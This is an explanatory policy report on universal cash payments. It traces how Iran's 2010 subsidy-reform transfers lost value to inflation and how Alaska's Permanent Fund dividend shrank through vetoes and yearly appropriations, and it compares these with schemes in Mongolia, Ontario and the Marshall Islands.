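Iran's urban consumer prices rose by 21% in 2011, 31% in 2012, 35% in 2013 and 15% in 2014, according to the central bank's index, which Karshenas and Tabatabai reproduce. Meskoub cites lower official figures for the first two years, 10% and 22%, and a rate of 40% by the time President Ahmadinejad left office in 2013. The payments started in December 2010, but the timing alone does not show that they caused all of this inflation.

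But inflation had already reached 30% in 2008, two years before the first payment, and then dropped to about 7% in early 2010. By late 2010 it was rising again, and Meskoub attributes this rise mainly to higher world commodity prices and to the central bank's lending for Maskan Mehr, a huge programme of low-cost housing.

The energy reform then directly caused a jump in fuel prices. It also doubled the price of bread overnight, according to *Cash Transfers, Food Consumption, and Nutrition of the Poor in Iran* (Mostafavi-Dehzooei, Salehi-Isfahani and Heshmatpour, 2020). Karshenas and Tabatabai cite an estimate that the higher prices of subsidised products added about 5% to the spending of the poorest tenth of households and no more than 2.4% to that of the richest. Other prices rose as farmers, factories and transport firms paid more for fuel.

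Enami, Lustig and Taqdiri (2019), in *Fiscal policy, inequality, and poverty in Iran*, estimate that removing the subsidies raised prices by about 21% in total. This equals the rise in the overall price index for 2011, so it probably includes some inflation that would have happened anyway. Monthly inflation sped up for about six months after the reform and then fell quickly, as one would expect after a one-time rise in costs. The government controlled prices and stockpiled goods at first, which probably delayed some of the increase until the controls broke down.

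The payments themselves could have caused inflation mainly through their funding gap, about 1.6% of GDP in the first year, which the central bank covered. If the central bank creates that much money and people spend it once in an economy that cannot produce more, prices rise by about 1.6%. The increase could be several times larger if the money keeps circulating, and it would recur each year the gap remained. Enami and colleagues cite a much larger gap, with payments almost twice the extra revenue over the first eighteen months. The size of the gap depends on whether one counts the revenue that utilities kept.

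Karshenas and Tabatabai doubt that the payments were inflationary in themselves. They point out that household consumption fell as a share of national spending, from 46.4% to 45.6%, when a spending boom should have raised it. This is weak evidence, because the years they compare end in March 2011, only three months after the payments began. They also argue that private savings had been funding part of the government's deficits, so households would probably save some of the cash.

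The collapse of the rial was probably the largest cause of inflation after 2011. The dollar rose 160%, from 10,000 to 26,000 rials. If imports made up a fifth of what households bought and sellers passed on the full increase, this alone would have raised consumer prices by 32%, about as much as prices rose in each of the two worst years. International sanctions were a major reason for the collapse. A presentation published by ESMAP, a World Bank energy programme, lists restricted access to foreign reserves and higher production costs among the effects of sanctions.

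These causes overlap. Money that the central bank created for the payments or for housing may have weakened the rial, and sanctions may have made the government borrow more by reducing its revenue. Perhaps for this reason, none of the main accounts estimates how much of the inflation the payments caused.

| Account | Role of the payments | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Karshenas and Tabatabai | Little or none in the first year | Energy prices at first, then sanctions, loose credit and the fall of the rial |
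| Meskoub | Some, through central bank borrowing | Housing credit, the rial, sanctions, energy costs and the end of price controls |
| Mostafavi-Dehzooei and colleagues | Some, because they exceeded the new energy revenue | Energy prices and the cost of foreign currency |
| ESMAP | Some, because the government printed money as its revenue fell | Sanctions, which cut access to foreign reserves, and production costs |

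The timing favours Karshenas and Tabatabai's view for the later years. The payment stayed at 455,000 rials while prices more than doubled, so it shrank relative to the economy, yet inflation kept rising until 2013. A fixed payment could have driven that rise only if the central bank was funding a growing part of it. The government could have avoided this risk altogether. Salehi-Isfahani concludes in *Iran's Subsidy Reform from Promise to Disappointment* that such payments should pay for themselves and not depend on the general budget.

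### How a flat payment can beat higher prices

A payment of equal size is worth much more to a poor household than to a rich one, while rising prices cost both roughly in proportion to what they spend. Suppose two families of four each receive $180 a month, as in Iran, their other income stays the same and prices rise by 21%:

| | Poor family | Rich family |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income before | $250 | $2,000 |
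| Income with the payment | $430 | $2,180 |
| What that buys at the old prices | $355 | $1,802 |
| Change | +42% | −10% |

A family gains if the payment, as a percentage of its other income, is larger than the percentage rise in prices. With a payment of $180 a month and a 21% rise in prices, families gain if their other income is below about $857 a month ($180 ÷ 0.21).

Karshenas and Tabatabai estimate that in 2011 the cash covered 42% of household spending for the poorest tenth in cities and 5% for the richest tenth. In the countryside it covered 80% and 10%. By the same test, their figures imply that the poorest 60% of urban households and the poorest 90% of rural ones would have gained even if the reform had caused the whole 21% rise in prices. If the reform raised prices only by the direct cost of energy and bread, almost everyone gained.

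Changes in household diets fit this calculation. Mostafavi-Dehzooei and colleagues found that in the poorest tenth, average monthly consumption of red meat rose from 90 grams per person in 2010 to 229 grams in 2011, and fruit consumption rose by about 60%. The richest tenth cut back on both. These figures are weights, so errors in measuring inflation cannot distort them. But the researchers ranked households by their 2010 spending, so the poorest tenth probably included some that were having an unusually bad year and would have recovered without the cash.

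A less favourable study, *Cash instead of subsidy*, estimates that the reform reduced households' real consumption by 7% to 9% and that the cash did not fully make up for the loss. It also finds that poverty fell in the first two years. Average consumption can fall while most poor households do better if a rich family loses more dollars than a poor family gains, as in the example above.

### The estimated fall in poverty

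Enami and Lustig (2018), in *The Wrecking Force of Inflation*, report that the direct effect of the reform was to cut the share of Iranians in poverty from 22.5% to 10.6%. The 2019 study by Enami and colleagues, which produced nearly the same figures, used household survey data from 2011 and 2012, when energy prices had already risen, to calculate how many people would have been poor without their cash payments. The 2018 figures may therefore also compare poverty with and without the payments, rather than before and after the reform.

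The poverty rate was about 22% without the payment and 12% with it. The payment reduced poverty from about 44% to 23% in the countryside and from 13% to 6% in cities. The higher figures are for a scenario in which Iran's government raised energy prices and gave nothing back, so they are a good measure of how much the poor needed the cash.

Measured poverty fell by less in estimates that use a lower poverty line. The ILO's *Iran* reproduces these estimates, in which 10.2% of Iranians were poor in 2009, 7.8% in 2010 and 5.2% in 2011. Poverty was therefore already falling before the payments could have had much effect, and it fell by another 2.6 points in the year when fuel and bread became far more expensive.

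The estimate of 22.5% may be somewhat too high because the method assumes prices would have been the same without the payments. If the payments caused some of the inflation, prices would have been lower without them, and fewer people would have been poor. This hardly matters for the poorest households. If a family's income rose by 42% with the cash, after adjusting for a 21% rise in prices, the family would have been far worse off without the cash even if prices had risen by only 15%.

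Enami and colleagues also estimate that Iran's transfers achieved only about 16% of the poverty reduction that the same money could have, because so much went to people who were not poor. Paying the rich as well was part of what it took to raise energy prices without riots.

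## Why Alaska's fund lasted while its dividend shrank

Alaska's first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000. The basic dividend in 2026 was also $1,000, although American prices have more than tripled since 1982 and the fund has grown to $91.9 billion. The main reason the fund lasted while the dividend lost value is that Alaska's constitution bars the legislature from spending the fund's principal but does not require the state to pay a dividend.

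### Equal shares for newcomers

In 1980, the legislature first planned to pay long-standing residents more than newcomers. Each adult would receive $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since 1959, when it became a state, so payments would range from $50 to $1,050. The Zobels, a couple who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued.

In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court voted eight to one to strike down Alaska's plan to pay larger dividends to longer-term residents. Alaska had argued that the larger payments would encourage people to stay. The Court replied that paying people for the 21 years before the law existed could not serve that aim. Alaska also wanted to reward residents for their past contributions, but the Court did not accept this as a legitimate purpose. It warned that if a state could pay people by length of residence, it might also set their university fees or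 taxes that way.

Alaska had warned that equal shares would endanger the fund because residents who expected to split the income with many future newcomers might press for quick profits from risky investments. This fear seems to have been exaggerated, since the fund has lasted more than forty years with equal shares.

After the ruling, the state paid every eligible resident the same $1,000. The ruling limits how Alaska can divide a dividend but does not require the state to pay one.

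### The 1999 vote

By 1999, oil production on Alaska's North Slope had fallen to about half its 1988 peak, and oil prices had hit record lows the previous winter. The state expected a gap of about $1 billion in a $2.3 billion budget, according to Reuters' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*. Governor Tony Knowles, a Democrat, proposed bringing back the income tax, but the state Senate unanimously rejected the idea. Knowles and most of the Republican-controlled legislature then agreed to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and asked voters for their opinion.

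The Alaska Legislature's *An Act Relating to income of the Alaska Permanent Fund* (1999) sets out the full ballot question, which proposed dividends of at least $1,700 in 1999 and 2000. The dividend would then drop to about $1,340 and grow with the fund. The 1998 dividend had been $1,540.88, so the plan meant an eventual cut of about 13%.

About 83% of voters said no, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Permanent Fund to Balance State Budget Advisory Question (1999)*. Oil companies had provided a third of the money for the "yes" campaign, and many supporters feared new taxes on industry or deeper cuts to services. The opponents agreed on little except keeping the dividend. Conservatives wanted to cut spending instead, environmentalists wanted higher taxes on oil companies, and advocates for the poor said a smaller dividend would hurt poor Alaskans most.

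Even without any growth, the $1,340 dividend the voters rejected would have been more than residents received in 2016 or 2026. But the plan's "guarantee" would have been an ordinary law, not a constitutional amendment, so a later legislature could have cut that dividend too.

### The 2016 veto and the 2017 ruling

The vote was only advisory, but legislators kept paying the dividend under the formula for another 16 years. Then oil prices fell again and left the state with a budget gap of about $3 billion, according to Saport (2017), in *New ISER report analyzes effect of Alaska fiscal options*. In May 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. A month later, Governor Bill Walker cut this to $695.65 million with a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out or reduce single items in a spending bill. Residents received $1,022 each,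 about half what they had expected.

The legislature could have overridden the veto with three-quarters of its members, or 45 of 60. It met in July but did not hold an override vote.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. Under the 1976 amendment, the fund's income goes to the general fund "unless otherwise provided by law". They argued that the dividend formula was such a law, so the dividend money should move each year without approval from the legislature or the governor.

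In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court rejected the argument that the state constitution reserves money for the dividend. The constitution generally forbids the state to reserve a source of revenue for one purpose, because its framers wanted legislators to weigh every programme against the others each year. In 1976 voters made an exception for mineral revenue going into the fund. The court found no sign in the ballot summary, newspapers or legislative debates that voters had also meant to reserve the money coming out. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs" unless voters amend the constitution again.

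The legislature had formally approved the money for the dividend every year since 1982, apparently because officials doubted that an automatic payment would be constitutional. Alaskans still had good reason to think that the payment was automatic. A state legal opinion had raised the constitutional problem in 1983, but nobody needed to resolve it as long as legislators and governors followed the formula.

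The plaintiffs complained that governors and legislators could now ignore a law that seemed to require the payment, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*. They were right, as a later document from the Alaska Legislature explains that legislators may take any amount from the fund's earnings reserve each year for any public purpose. This also weakens the 5% limit on withdrawals that the legislature adopted in 2018, because that limit is an ordinary law too.

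### Why a yearly vote weakens the dividend

A full dividend requires a majority in both chambers and a governor who does not veto it. The governor can reduce the amount but cannot add to it, so either chamber or the governor can force a smaller payment. By contrast, the principal is hard to spend because voters would first have to approve a constitutional amendment.

This mattered little while oil money covered public services. When the money ran short, the state had to raise taxes, cut services, withdraw more from the fund or pay a smaller dividend. Alaska has no state income tax or statewide sales tax, and creating either would require a law that many voters would dislike. To cut the dividend, legislators only have to budget less for it. When oil prices were high in 2022, they approved a dividend of more than $3,200 a person.

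Spending on public services fell along with the dividend, so growth in services does not explain why the dividend shrank. Between the 2016 and 2026 fiscal years, the state's general spending fell by $2.6 billion after inflation, according to the University of Alaska's Institute of Social and Economic Research (ISER, 2026). Dividends accounted for $1 billion of that drop, and the operating budget, which pays for services, accounted for $1.6 billion.

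Inflation-proofing the principal also takes a yearly vote, and legislators often don't approve the transfer. They approved none in 2025, 2026, or five of the ten years before that, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). Under the formula, transfers over the twelve years would have totaled $17.5 billion, but legislators approved $12.8 billion.

| Part of the system | What it depends on | What happened |
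|---|---|---|
| Saving at least 25% of mineral royalties | The constitution | The fund received $535 million in 2026 |
| Leaving the principal invested | The constitution | The state has not spent it |
| Inflation-proofing the principal | A vote every year | No transfer in seven of the last twelve years |
| Paying the dividend under the formula | A vote every year, and no veto | The state followed the formula until 2016 |

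Deven Mitchell, who runs the corporation that manages the fund, points out that skipping inflation-proofing does less harm than cutting a dividend, because the money stays in the fund. Legislators can also make up for skipped transfers later, as they did in 2020, when they transferred $4.8 billion although only $758 million was required. They have budgeted the full $1.49 billion for inflation-proofing in the 2027 fiscal year.

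### The 2026 payment

In October 2026, residents received a $1,000 dividend and $200 of energy relief. According to Brad Keithley's *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026), the formula would have paid them roughly $3,900. Keithley campaigns against using dividend cuts to balance the budget, but his figure is plausible. The fund's income from 2024 to 2026 alone would produce a dividend of about $3,190, and reaching $3,900 would take about $4.1 billion more income from 2022 and 2023 combined, a modest amount for a fund of that size.

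The state therefore withheld about $2,700 a person, or $10,800 for a family of four. For 600,000 recipients, the total is $1.62 billion:

($3,900 − $1,200) × 600,000 = $1.62 billion

Keithley puts the total at about $1.8 billion, which would require about 667,000 recipients. The state announced nearly 600,000, so the total was probably lower.

A full dividend would have cost about $2.3 billion, almost 60% of the $4.0 billion that the state is withdrawing from the fund this fiscal year. To pay it without cutting services, legislators would have needed $1.62 billion from taxes, oil or larger withdrawals.

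### Who loses most

A dividend cut takes the same number of dollars from everyone, so it takes a much larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's. *Economic Impacts of Alaska Fiscal Options 2026*, by Watson, Burke and colleagues (2026) at ISER, compares ways to close the state's deficit. The governor's office partly funded the research. *Does “Pro-Math” mean “Pro-Wealthy”?*, by the campaigner Keithley (2026), uses ISER's estimates to calculate what each fifth of households, ranked by income, would lose if the state raised $500 million. The last column of the table scales those losses up to the $1.62 billion that the state withheld in 2026.

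| Households | Share of income lost per $500 million of dividend cuts | Share of income lost at $1.62 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 5.03% | About 16% |
| Middle fifth | 1.74% | About 6% |
| Richest fifth | 0.62% | About 2% |
| Every group, if the state used a flat income tax instead | 1.20% | About 4% |

The last column is rough because ISER's estimates were for only $100 million, but the pattern is probably right. Matthew Berman, another ISER economist, has called dividend cuts "the most regressive tax ever proposed", meaning they take a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich.

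Families with children lose more from dividend cuts because each child receives a dividend. A couple with three children lost about $13,500 in 2026, while a couple without children lost $5,400. For this reason, Berman and Reamey compared dividend cuts with taxes in *Effect of Alaska Fiscal Options On Children and Families* (2017).

Supporters of the cuts point out that the federal government taxes dividends. ISER estimates that it takes 14% of the money, so when the state withholds $1 billion, Alaskan households lose only $860 million. Keithley accepts the estimate but argues that most other taxes would cost Alaskans less than the cuts do, because tourists and seasonal workers would pay part of them. ISER's estimates suggest that residents would pay only about 68% of a sales tax that was higher in summer. Raising $1.62 billion that way would cost Alaskan households about $1.1 billion, compared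 with about $1.4 billion through dividend cuts.

Most new taxes would also take a larger share of income from working-class Alaskans than from the rich, according to The Alaska Current's *Most new taxes would hit working-class Alaskans harder than the rich* (2026). Keithley's figures show the same for sales taxes, though the difference is smaller than with dividend cuts. ArcticToday's *Raising oil, corporate taxes is least-painful option for reducing Alaska deficits* (2026) reports that higher oil and business taxes would do the least damage to jobs and incomes. But the ISER study modelled the oil option simply as an increase in state revenue, so it cannot show how companies would respond to a particular tax.

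These estimates are a good guide to whether the state should raise money through dividend cuts or taxes, because it could pay for the same services either way. They are much less useful for choosing between dividends and services, because the table includes what a poor family loses when its dividend shrinks but not what it gains from the school or clinic that the money pays for. The ISER study did not specify which services the state would cut, so it can't be used to estimate that gain.

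### The case for smaller dividends

Supporters of smaller dividends can point to the fund's history. When legislators drafted the 1976 amendment, a committee report listed a dividend as only one possible use of the income, along with adding to the principal. The 1999 ballot question claimed that the fund's original purpose was to provide earnings to use once oil revenue declined, which has now happened. The state also provides services that a dividend cannot easily buy. A family in a remote village can spend $3,900 on food or fuel, but it cannot hire a teacher or a police officer.

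Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that his 2016 veto was necessary if there were to be dividends in future. By June 2026, he was running for governor again, and he and his running mate proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 per person. They said this would go a long way towards closing the deficit, according to Stone (2026), in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*.

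Such a payment would cost about $6 billion, more than half of the $10.6 billion of uncommitted earnings in the fund. At the 2026 rate of $1,200 a person, the state would save about $720 million a year and recover the cost in a little over eight years. A resident who invested the $10,000 and earned 5% a year after inflation could take out $500 a year, less than half of the 2026 dividend, and children born after the payment would get nothing.

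A different argument concerns the total that the state withdraws. If legislators had paid the full dividend in 2026 and taken the extra $1.62 billion from the fund to keep services unchanged, they would have withdrawn about $5.6 billion, or 6.1% of what the fund held in June. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Half a Century of the Alaska Permanent Fund* reports an average return of 8.08% a year over the past decade, or about 5% after inflation of roughly 3%. Even if the next decade were as good, withdrawing 6.1% a year would slowly shrink the fund's real value.

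This is a strong argument for limiting the total withdrawal, but it does not settle how to divide the money. A legislature could keep to the 5% limit and pay out all of the withdrawal as dividends, or none.

### After the November 2026 elections

Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat, won the governorship in November 2026 with 50.8% of the vote (Bickerton 2026, *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*). On 7 December he will replace Mike Dunleavy, a term-limited Republican. The bipartisan coalition that runs the state House kept control (Luchs 2026, *The bipartisan governing coalition maintained control of the Alaska House of Representatives*) and expected to hold at least 23 of the 40 seats (Smith 2026, *Incoming Alaska House majority coalition names House speaker, leadership positions*). In the Senate, three Republicans left the governing coalition, which now has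 11 of the 20 seats, the smallest possible majority (Brooks 2026, *Alaska Senate’s coalition majority shrinks to bare minimum as three Republicans leave*).

The two coalitions have enough votes to pass a budget, but they could lose their majority if one senator leaves. They have about 34 votes, 11 short of the 45 needed to override a spending veto, so Kreiss-Tomkins could cut the dividend as Walker did. As a legislator in 2019, Kreiss-Tomkins argued that governors have too much power over the budget, according to Green's *What 17 years of Kreiss-Tomkins' writing shows about how he thinks* (2026).

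A return to the full formula looks unlikely. During the campaign, Kreiss-Tomkins first said that taxes on many people or businesses had to be part of the discussion. By October, the candidate was sceptical of a sales tax, had made no commitment on an income tax and was proposing only two changes to corporate tax. These changes might raise up to $165 million a year, about a tenth of what the state withheld from dividends in 2026. If all of it went to residents, each would receive $275 more.

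According to Keithley (2026), in *The fiscal amendment*, Kreiss-Tomkins wants to amend the part of the constitution that covers the fund, and would consider adding the dividend to it as part of a wider deal on taxes and the formula. A legislative working group that Kreiss-Tomkins helped lead in 2021 recommended giving residents half of the yearly withdrawal, the share that Keithley wants the constitution to guarantee. In 2026 that would have been $2.0 billion, or about $3,300 each, which is nearly $1.3 billion more than the state paid.

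How well a constitutional amendment protected the dividend would depend on its wording. It could fix the dividend's share of the withdrawal, so that legislators could not reduce that share without asking voters. Or it could require legislators to follow a formula in ordinary law, as a 2022 draft by a House committee would have done, but they could still pass a law with a less generous formula. Fixing the share would protect residents better, but it would shift the risk to public services. If oil revenue fell by $500 million, legislators could not cut the dividend's share and would have to make up the full amount through taxes or cuts to services.

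An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber (27 House members and 14 senators) before it goes to voters. If the coalitions have 23 House members and 11 senators, they will need at least four more votes in the House and three in the Senate, probably from Republicans who have chosen not to join them.

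## How Iran's payment lost its value and why other schemes ended

Iran's government began paying residents 455,000 rials a month in December 2010 and did not change the amount until May 2022. *Social protection in Iran* (Haji Hosseini and Bilo, 2022) reports that the payment was worth about $45 at the start and about $1.50 in 2021. It lost about 97% of its dollar value without any government deciding to cut it, whereas Alaska's legislators have to vote for a smaller dividend.

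### From $45 to $1.50

How much a fixed payment loses depends on how fast prices rise and for how long:

Value after t years = original value ÷ (1 + yearly inflation)^t

If prices rise by 25% a year, a fixed payment buys 80% as much after one year, a third as much after five years and about a tenth as much after ten.

Iran's prices rose faster than that at first. By 2013 they were about 2.1 times their 2010 level, so 455,000 rials bought a little less than half as much. The loss in dollars was greater, because the rial fell faster than prices rose. *As economy struggles, Pezeshkian eyes reining in cash handouts* (Sinaiee, 2025) puts the payment at about $15 in August 2013, a third of its original dollar value. The dollar figure therefore overstates the loss for families who spend most of their money on local rent, bread and transport.

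The payment also reduced poverty less over time. Economic Research Forum's *Poverty reduction efforts in Iran* estimates that it lowered the poverty rate by 11.3 percentage points in 2011/12 but by only 6.4 points in 2015/16, when it bought about half as much. Over those years, poverty rose from 20.6% to 31.1% in the countryside and from 4.8% to 7.5% in cities. Rural families had gained most from the payment because it covered more of their spending, so they also lost most as its value fell. Sanctions and lost jobs explain part of the rise in poverty, but they matter less for the decline in the payment's effect, because each estimate compares poverty with and without the payment in the same year.

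### Why no government raised or abolished it

The government did not have the money to raise the payment. The payments office already ran a deficit in its first year, and the government then stopped raising fuel prices, so the revenue that funded the payment also lost value. For example, a government might collect 100 billion rials from higher fuel prices and pay all of it out. If other prices then double while the fuel price and the payment stay the same, the budget still balances, but the payment buys half as much. Doubling only the payment would require another 100 billion rials.

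The government could have found the money by raising fuel prices again, but that was dangerous. When it raised petrol prices by 50% to 200% in November 2019, protests broke out across the country, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news organisation.

Leaving the payment alone cut its yearly cost from nearly $40 billion, when it was worth $45 a month, to about $1.3 billion, when it was worth $1.50. By 2021, abolishing it would have saved little more and would have taken money from nearly every family on the same day. IranWire's *Iran to cut cash subsidies for 27 million people* quotes Ali Kord, a member of parliament, warning that cutting the payment could cause protests "although the subsidy amount is low".

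Governments instead tried to remove the rich from the list of recipients. President Hassan Rouhani's government tried several times between 2013 and 2021 but, according to Sinaiee, lacked a transparent tax database that could identify the rich. Haji Hosseini and Bilo report that an attempt to remove the richest 30% failed for political reasons.

Better data would not have saved much money either. In 2020, 93% of Iranian households still received the payment, and the government's welfare database classed only 8% of those as affluent, 57% as middle-income and 35% as needy. Any large saving therefore had to come from middle-income families. The database also made mistakes because it counted money passing through bank accounts, so a family paying large medical bills could look rich.

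This explanation is an inference from the incentives governments faced, and sanctions may have left ministers little choice in some years. But the amount also stayed the same in the years after the 2015 nuclear agreement, when sanctions eased, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### A new payment for each subsidy cut

When Iran's governments did give households more, they usually created a new payment as they cut another subsidy.

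| Start | Subsidy that the government cut | New monthly payment | Value at the start | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | Fuel, electricity, water and bread | 455,000 rials each for nearly everyone | $45 | $1.50 in 2021 |
| Late 2019 | Petrol | 550,000 rials for a person living alone, less per head in larger families | Just over $4 | Under $2 in 2021 |
| May 2022 | Cheap dollars for food importers | 3 or 4 million rials each, except for the richest tenth | $10 to $14 | $3.74 to $5 in April 2025 |
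| January 2026 | Cheap dollars for most remaining imports of basic goods | 10 million rials each in food credit for about 80 million people | $7 | About $3.45 in November 2026 |

In 2018, after the United States left the nuclear agreement, Iran's government began selling dollars to importers of food and other basic goods far below the market price. This used about $100 billion of its foreign reserves in four years, according to *Challenges for Food Subsidy Reform* (Tajmazinani, 2024). In its 2022 reform, President Ebrahim Raisi's government stopped the sales and promised needy families electronic food vouchers, but it paid cash because the voucher system was not ready.

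The poorest 30% of Iranians each received 4 million rials a month, and the next 60% received 3 million. These sums were roughly seven to nine times the old payment in rials, but worth less than a third of the original $45. The richest tenth received nothing, so the payment was no longer close to universal.

Tajmazinani criticises the scheme for not indexing the payments, which would have raised them automatically as prices rose. The rial fell from 280,000 to about 800,000 to the dollar in the next three years, and the payments lost almost two-thirds of their dollar value.

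Inflation reduced the value of Iran's payment to households, which was fixed in rials, but it increased the subsidy to importers who could buy dollars from the government at a fixed rate. In January 2026 some importers could still buy dollars for 285,000 rials, close to the market price in May 2022, while the market price had risen to about 1.42 million, according to NIAC's *Iran Moves to End Preferential Exchange Rates*. Their discount had grown to 80%.

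### The plan to remove 18 million people

In May 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian's government was preparing to remove about 18 million better-off recipients and direct the money to poorer families. Cash payments were due to cost 3,240 trillion rials that year, or about $4 billion.

Suppose all 18 million were receiving 3 million rials a month. Removing them would save about $810 million a year:

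18 million × 3 million rials × 12 months ÷ 800,000 rials per dollar = $810 million

That is a fifth of the budget, but only about $1.10 a month for each of the roughly 60 million people who would remain.

The same idea would have achieved more a decade earlier. The Economic Research Forum article proposed ending payments to the richest 40% and giving the money to the poorest 40%, which would have doubled the poorest group's payment. In 2015/16, when the payment had lost about half its purchasing power, doubling it would have restored its original value. In 2025, doubling a $4 payment would have raised it to $8.

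The plan's numbers also changed. IranWire reported a target of 27 million people, 7 million of whom the government had already removed. Removals continued during the 2026 war. In one month that autumn, the list shrank by 297,000 people, according to the Persian-language article *297,000 People Removed from the Cash-Payment List* (Asgari, 2026).

### The food credit of January 2026

Protests over the collapse of the rial and the cost of living began on 28 December 2025. The government then ended cheap dollars for most imports of basic goods, but kept them for wheat and medicine. It also announced the food credit, which would give each person 10 million rials a month to spend on foods such as rice, meat, eggs and cooking oil. The older cash payments would continue.

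Financial Tribune's *Iran Rolls Out Support Plan With Nationwide Food Voucher Credit* reports that the government deposited the first four months' credit at once, and that about 260,000 shops would accept it. The new scheme added 20 million people to the roughly 60 million covered by earlier food vouchers. The government was widening its support again eight months after preparing to drop 18 million people from the cash payments.

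The credit did not calm the protests. Ma (2026) reported in *Iran's $7 monthly payments fail to ease spiraling economic unrest* that the credit was worth $7 a month when food prices were 64% higher than a year earlier. Ma also reported that the money would come from the $10 billion a year that Iran had been spending on import subsidies.

A rough calculation suggests this was affordable. By selling a dollar for 1.42 million rials instead of 285,000, the government gained 1.135 million rials. On $10 billion a year, the gain would be about 11,350 trillion rials, while paying 80 million people 10 million rials a month would cost 9,600 trillion a year.

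This funding source even offered some protection against a falling currency. At the late November 2026 rate of 2.9 million rials to the dollar, the same $10 billion would have funded a credit of about 27 million rials a month. But the government needed the dollars, which Iran earned mainly by exporting oil.

Officials had promised to raise the credit as prices rose. NIAC's *Iran’s New Consumer Coupon Program Attempts to Stabilize Essential Goods* reports that, before the launch, a member of parliament's social commission said the credit would fully cover any increase in the cost of 11 basic foods. An earlier voucher scheme lasted only about a year from mid-2023. Pezeshkian's government stopped it, largely because of its cost and fears of inflation.

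MERIP, a publication on Middle Eastern politics, argues that Iranian governments have repeatedly replaced public support with cash that soon loses its value. Events since 2010 support this criticism, but the old subsidies did not reliably help households either. According to the same article, the importer Debsh Tea received billions of cheap dollars for essential imports and allegedly sold a large share of them on the open market.

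### What happened to the credit during the war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In April the 11 subsidised foods cost 148% more than a year before, according to Financial Tribune's *Food Prices in Iran Jump 148% as Household Burden Deepens*. Basic food for a family of four cost about 195 million rials a month, and the credit covered a fifth of that. Some of the price increase came before the war, since prices had risen sharply during 2025 and again after importers lost access to cheap dollars.

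A Tehran resident quoted in *Iranians struggle to buy food as war drives up prices* (Ameri, 2026) said in June that the credit had not changed since it was introduced, although the price of chicken had more than doubled and that of milk had risen by nearly 50%. For a family that spent half its credit on chicken and half on milk, keeping the promise would have meant raising the credit by at least 75%, to 17.5 million rials.

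The government made the credit usable for more products instead. In July, Radio Farda's *High Prices Overtake the Value of the Food Voucher* (2026) quoted a member of parliament, Peyman Falsafi, as saying the list had grown from 11 items to dozens, including pizza cheese and, in some places, mineral water. This gave families more choice but did not let them buy more food.

The credit's dollar value kept falling. Fortune (2026) reported a rate of 1.8 million rials to the dollar in May, which made the credit worth about $5.60. In July the United States reimposed a naval blockade, and the Washington Post estimated that it was costing Iran $3 billion to $4 billion a month. According to Abraham's *Iran cuts subsidies as US blockade deepens economic crisis*, a dollar cost 2.9 million rials by late November, which made the credit worth about $3.45. If the older cash payments were still 3 or 4 million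 rials, they were worth between $1 and $1.40.

In early October the government postponed an increase in the voucher credit because its economic officials could not agree on the amount (Asgari, 2026, *Increase in Voucher Credit Postponed*). A week later, *Criticism of the 500,000-Toman Voucher Increase* (Asgari, 2026) described a rise of 5 million rials as less than the price of one chicken. That rise would have increased the credit by 50%, while food prices had more than doubled in a year. On 26 October the government's spokesperson said that the government was still preparing a larger credit (Republika, 2026, *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar*).

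By late November the government had also begun to cut the bread and petrol subsidies, and Pezeshkian had said on television, "We have no money." No design could have fully protected households from a war and a blockade. But the credit had the same weakness as the 2010 payment, because each increase depended on ministers agreeing to spend more just when they had less money.

### Mongolia, Ontario and the Marshall Islands

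Mongolia's payment ended much more quickly. Before the 2008 election, both main parties promised citizens cash from the country's mines. The government set up a fund for mineral income and paid all citizens from 2010, but it spent the income as it came in and spent some of it early by taking advance payment for coal. In 2012 mineral income weakened and an election brought in a new government. The state stopped the universal payments and went back to paying for children only.

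Ontario, a Canadian province, began a three-year basic income pilot in 2017 for several thousand people on low incomes. Its payments shrank as recipients earned more, so it was not a dividend. During the 2018 election campaign, the Progressive Conservatives said they would let the pilot finish, but they cancelled it within weeks of taking office. Most residents had never received a payment, so few voters lost money.

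In late 2025, the Marshall Islands, a small Pacific country, began regular payments to its resident citizens from a trust fund it built up under an agreement with the United States. This is closer to Alaska's method than to Iran's, but the scheme is about a year old and has not yet been through a bad run of investment returns or a change of government.

### What separates the schemes that lasted

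| Scheme | Source of the money | Recipients | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Returns on a saved fund | Nearly all residents | Paid every year since 1982, well below the legal formula since 2016 |
| Iran | Current revenue and central bank money | Nearly everyone, later about 90% | Paid since 2010, but nearly worthless by 2021 |
| Mongolia | Current mineral income | All citizens | Ended after about two years |
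| Ontario | The provincial budget | Several thousand people on low incomes | Cancelled in its second year |
| Marshall Islands | A trust fund | Resident citizens | Too new to judge |

A saved fund seems to help most in keeping payments going. Mongolia's payment depended on mineral income and Iran's on domestic fuel prices, and both ran into trouble when revenue fell short. Alaska could still pay from its investments when its oil revenue fell, although it now spends most of what it withdraws on public services.

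Indexing matters most where inflation is high. After ten years, a fixed payment buys 82% as much at 2% inflation, but only about 7% as much at 30%. But an indexed payment also needs revenue that rises with prices, which Iran lacked once it stopped raising fuel prices.

Paying nearly everyone appears to protect a scheme from abolition, but not from shrinking. Iran's payment has lasted under four presidents, two of whom tried to remove large groups from it, while Ontario's government ended its pilot with little resistance. Mongolia is a clear exception, since its payments went to all citizens and still ended. Paying nearly everyone also makes increases expensive, because an extra dollar a month for 80 million people costs $960 million a year.

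Legal status gave these payments limited protection. Iran's parliament created its payment by law, and the payment remained lawful as it lost its value. Alaska's dividend formula is also still law. To protect a payment, a law would have to guarantee the amount, the adjustment for inflation and the source of the money, and even then a government without revenue could not keep the guarantee.

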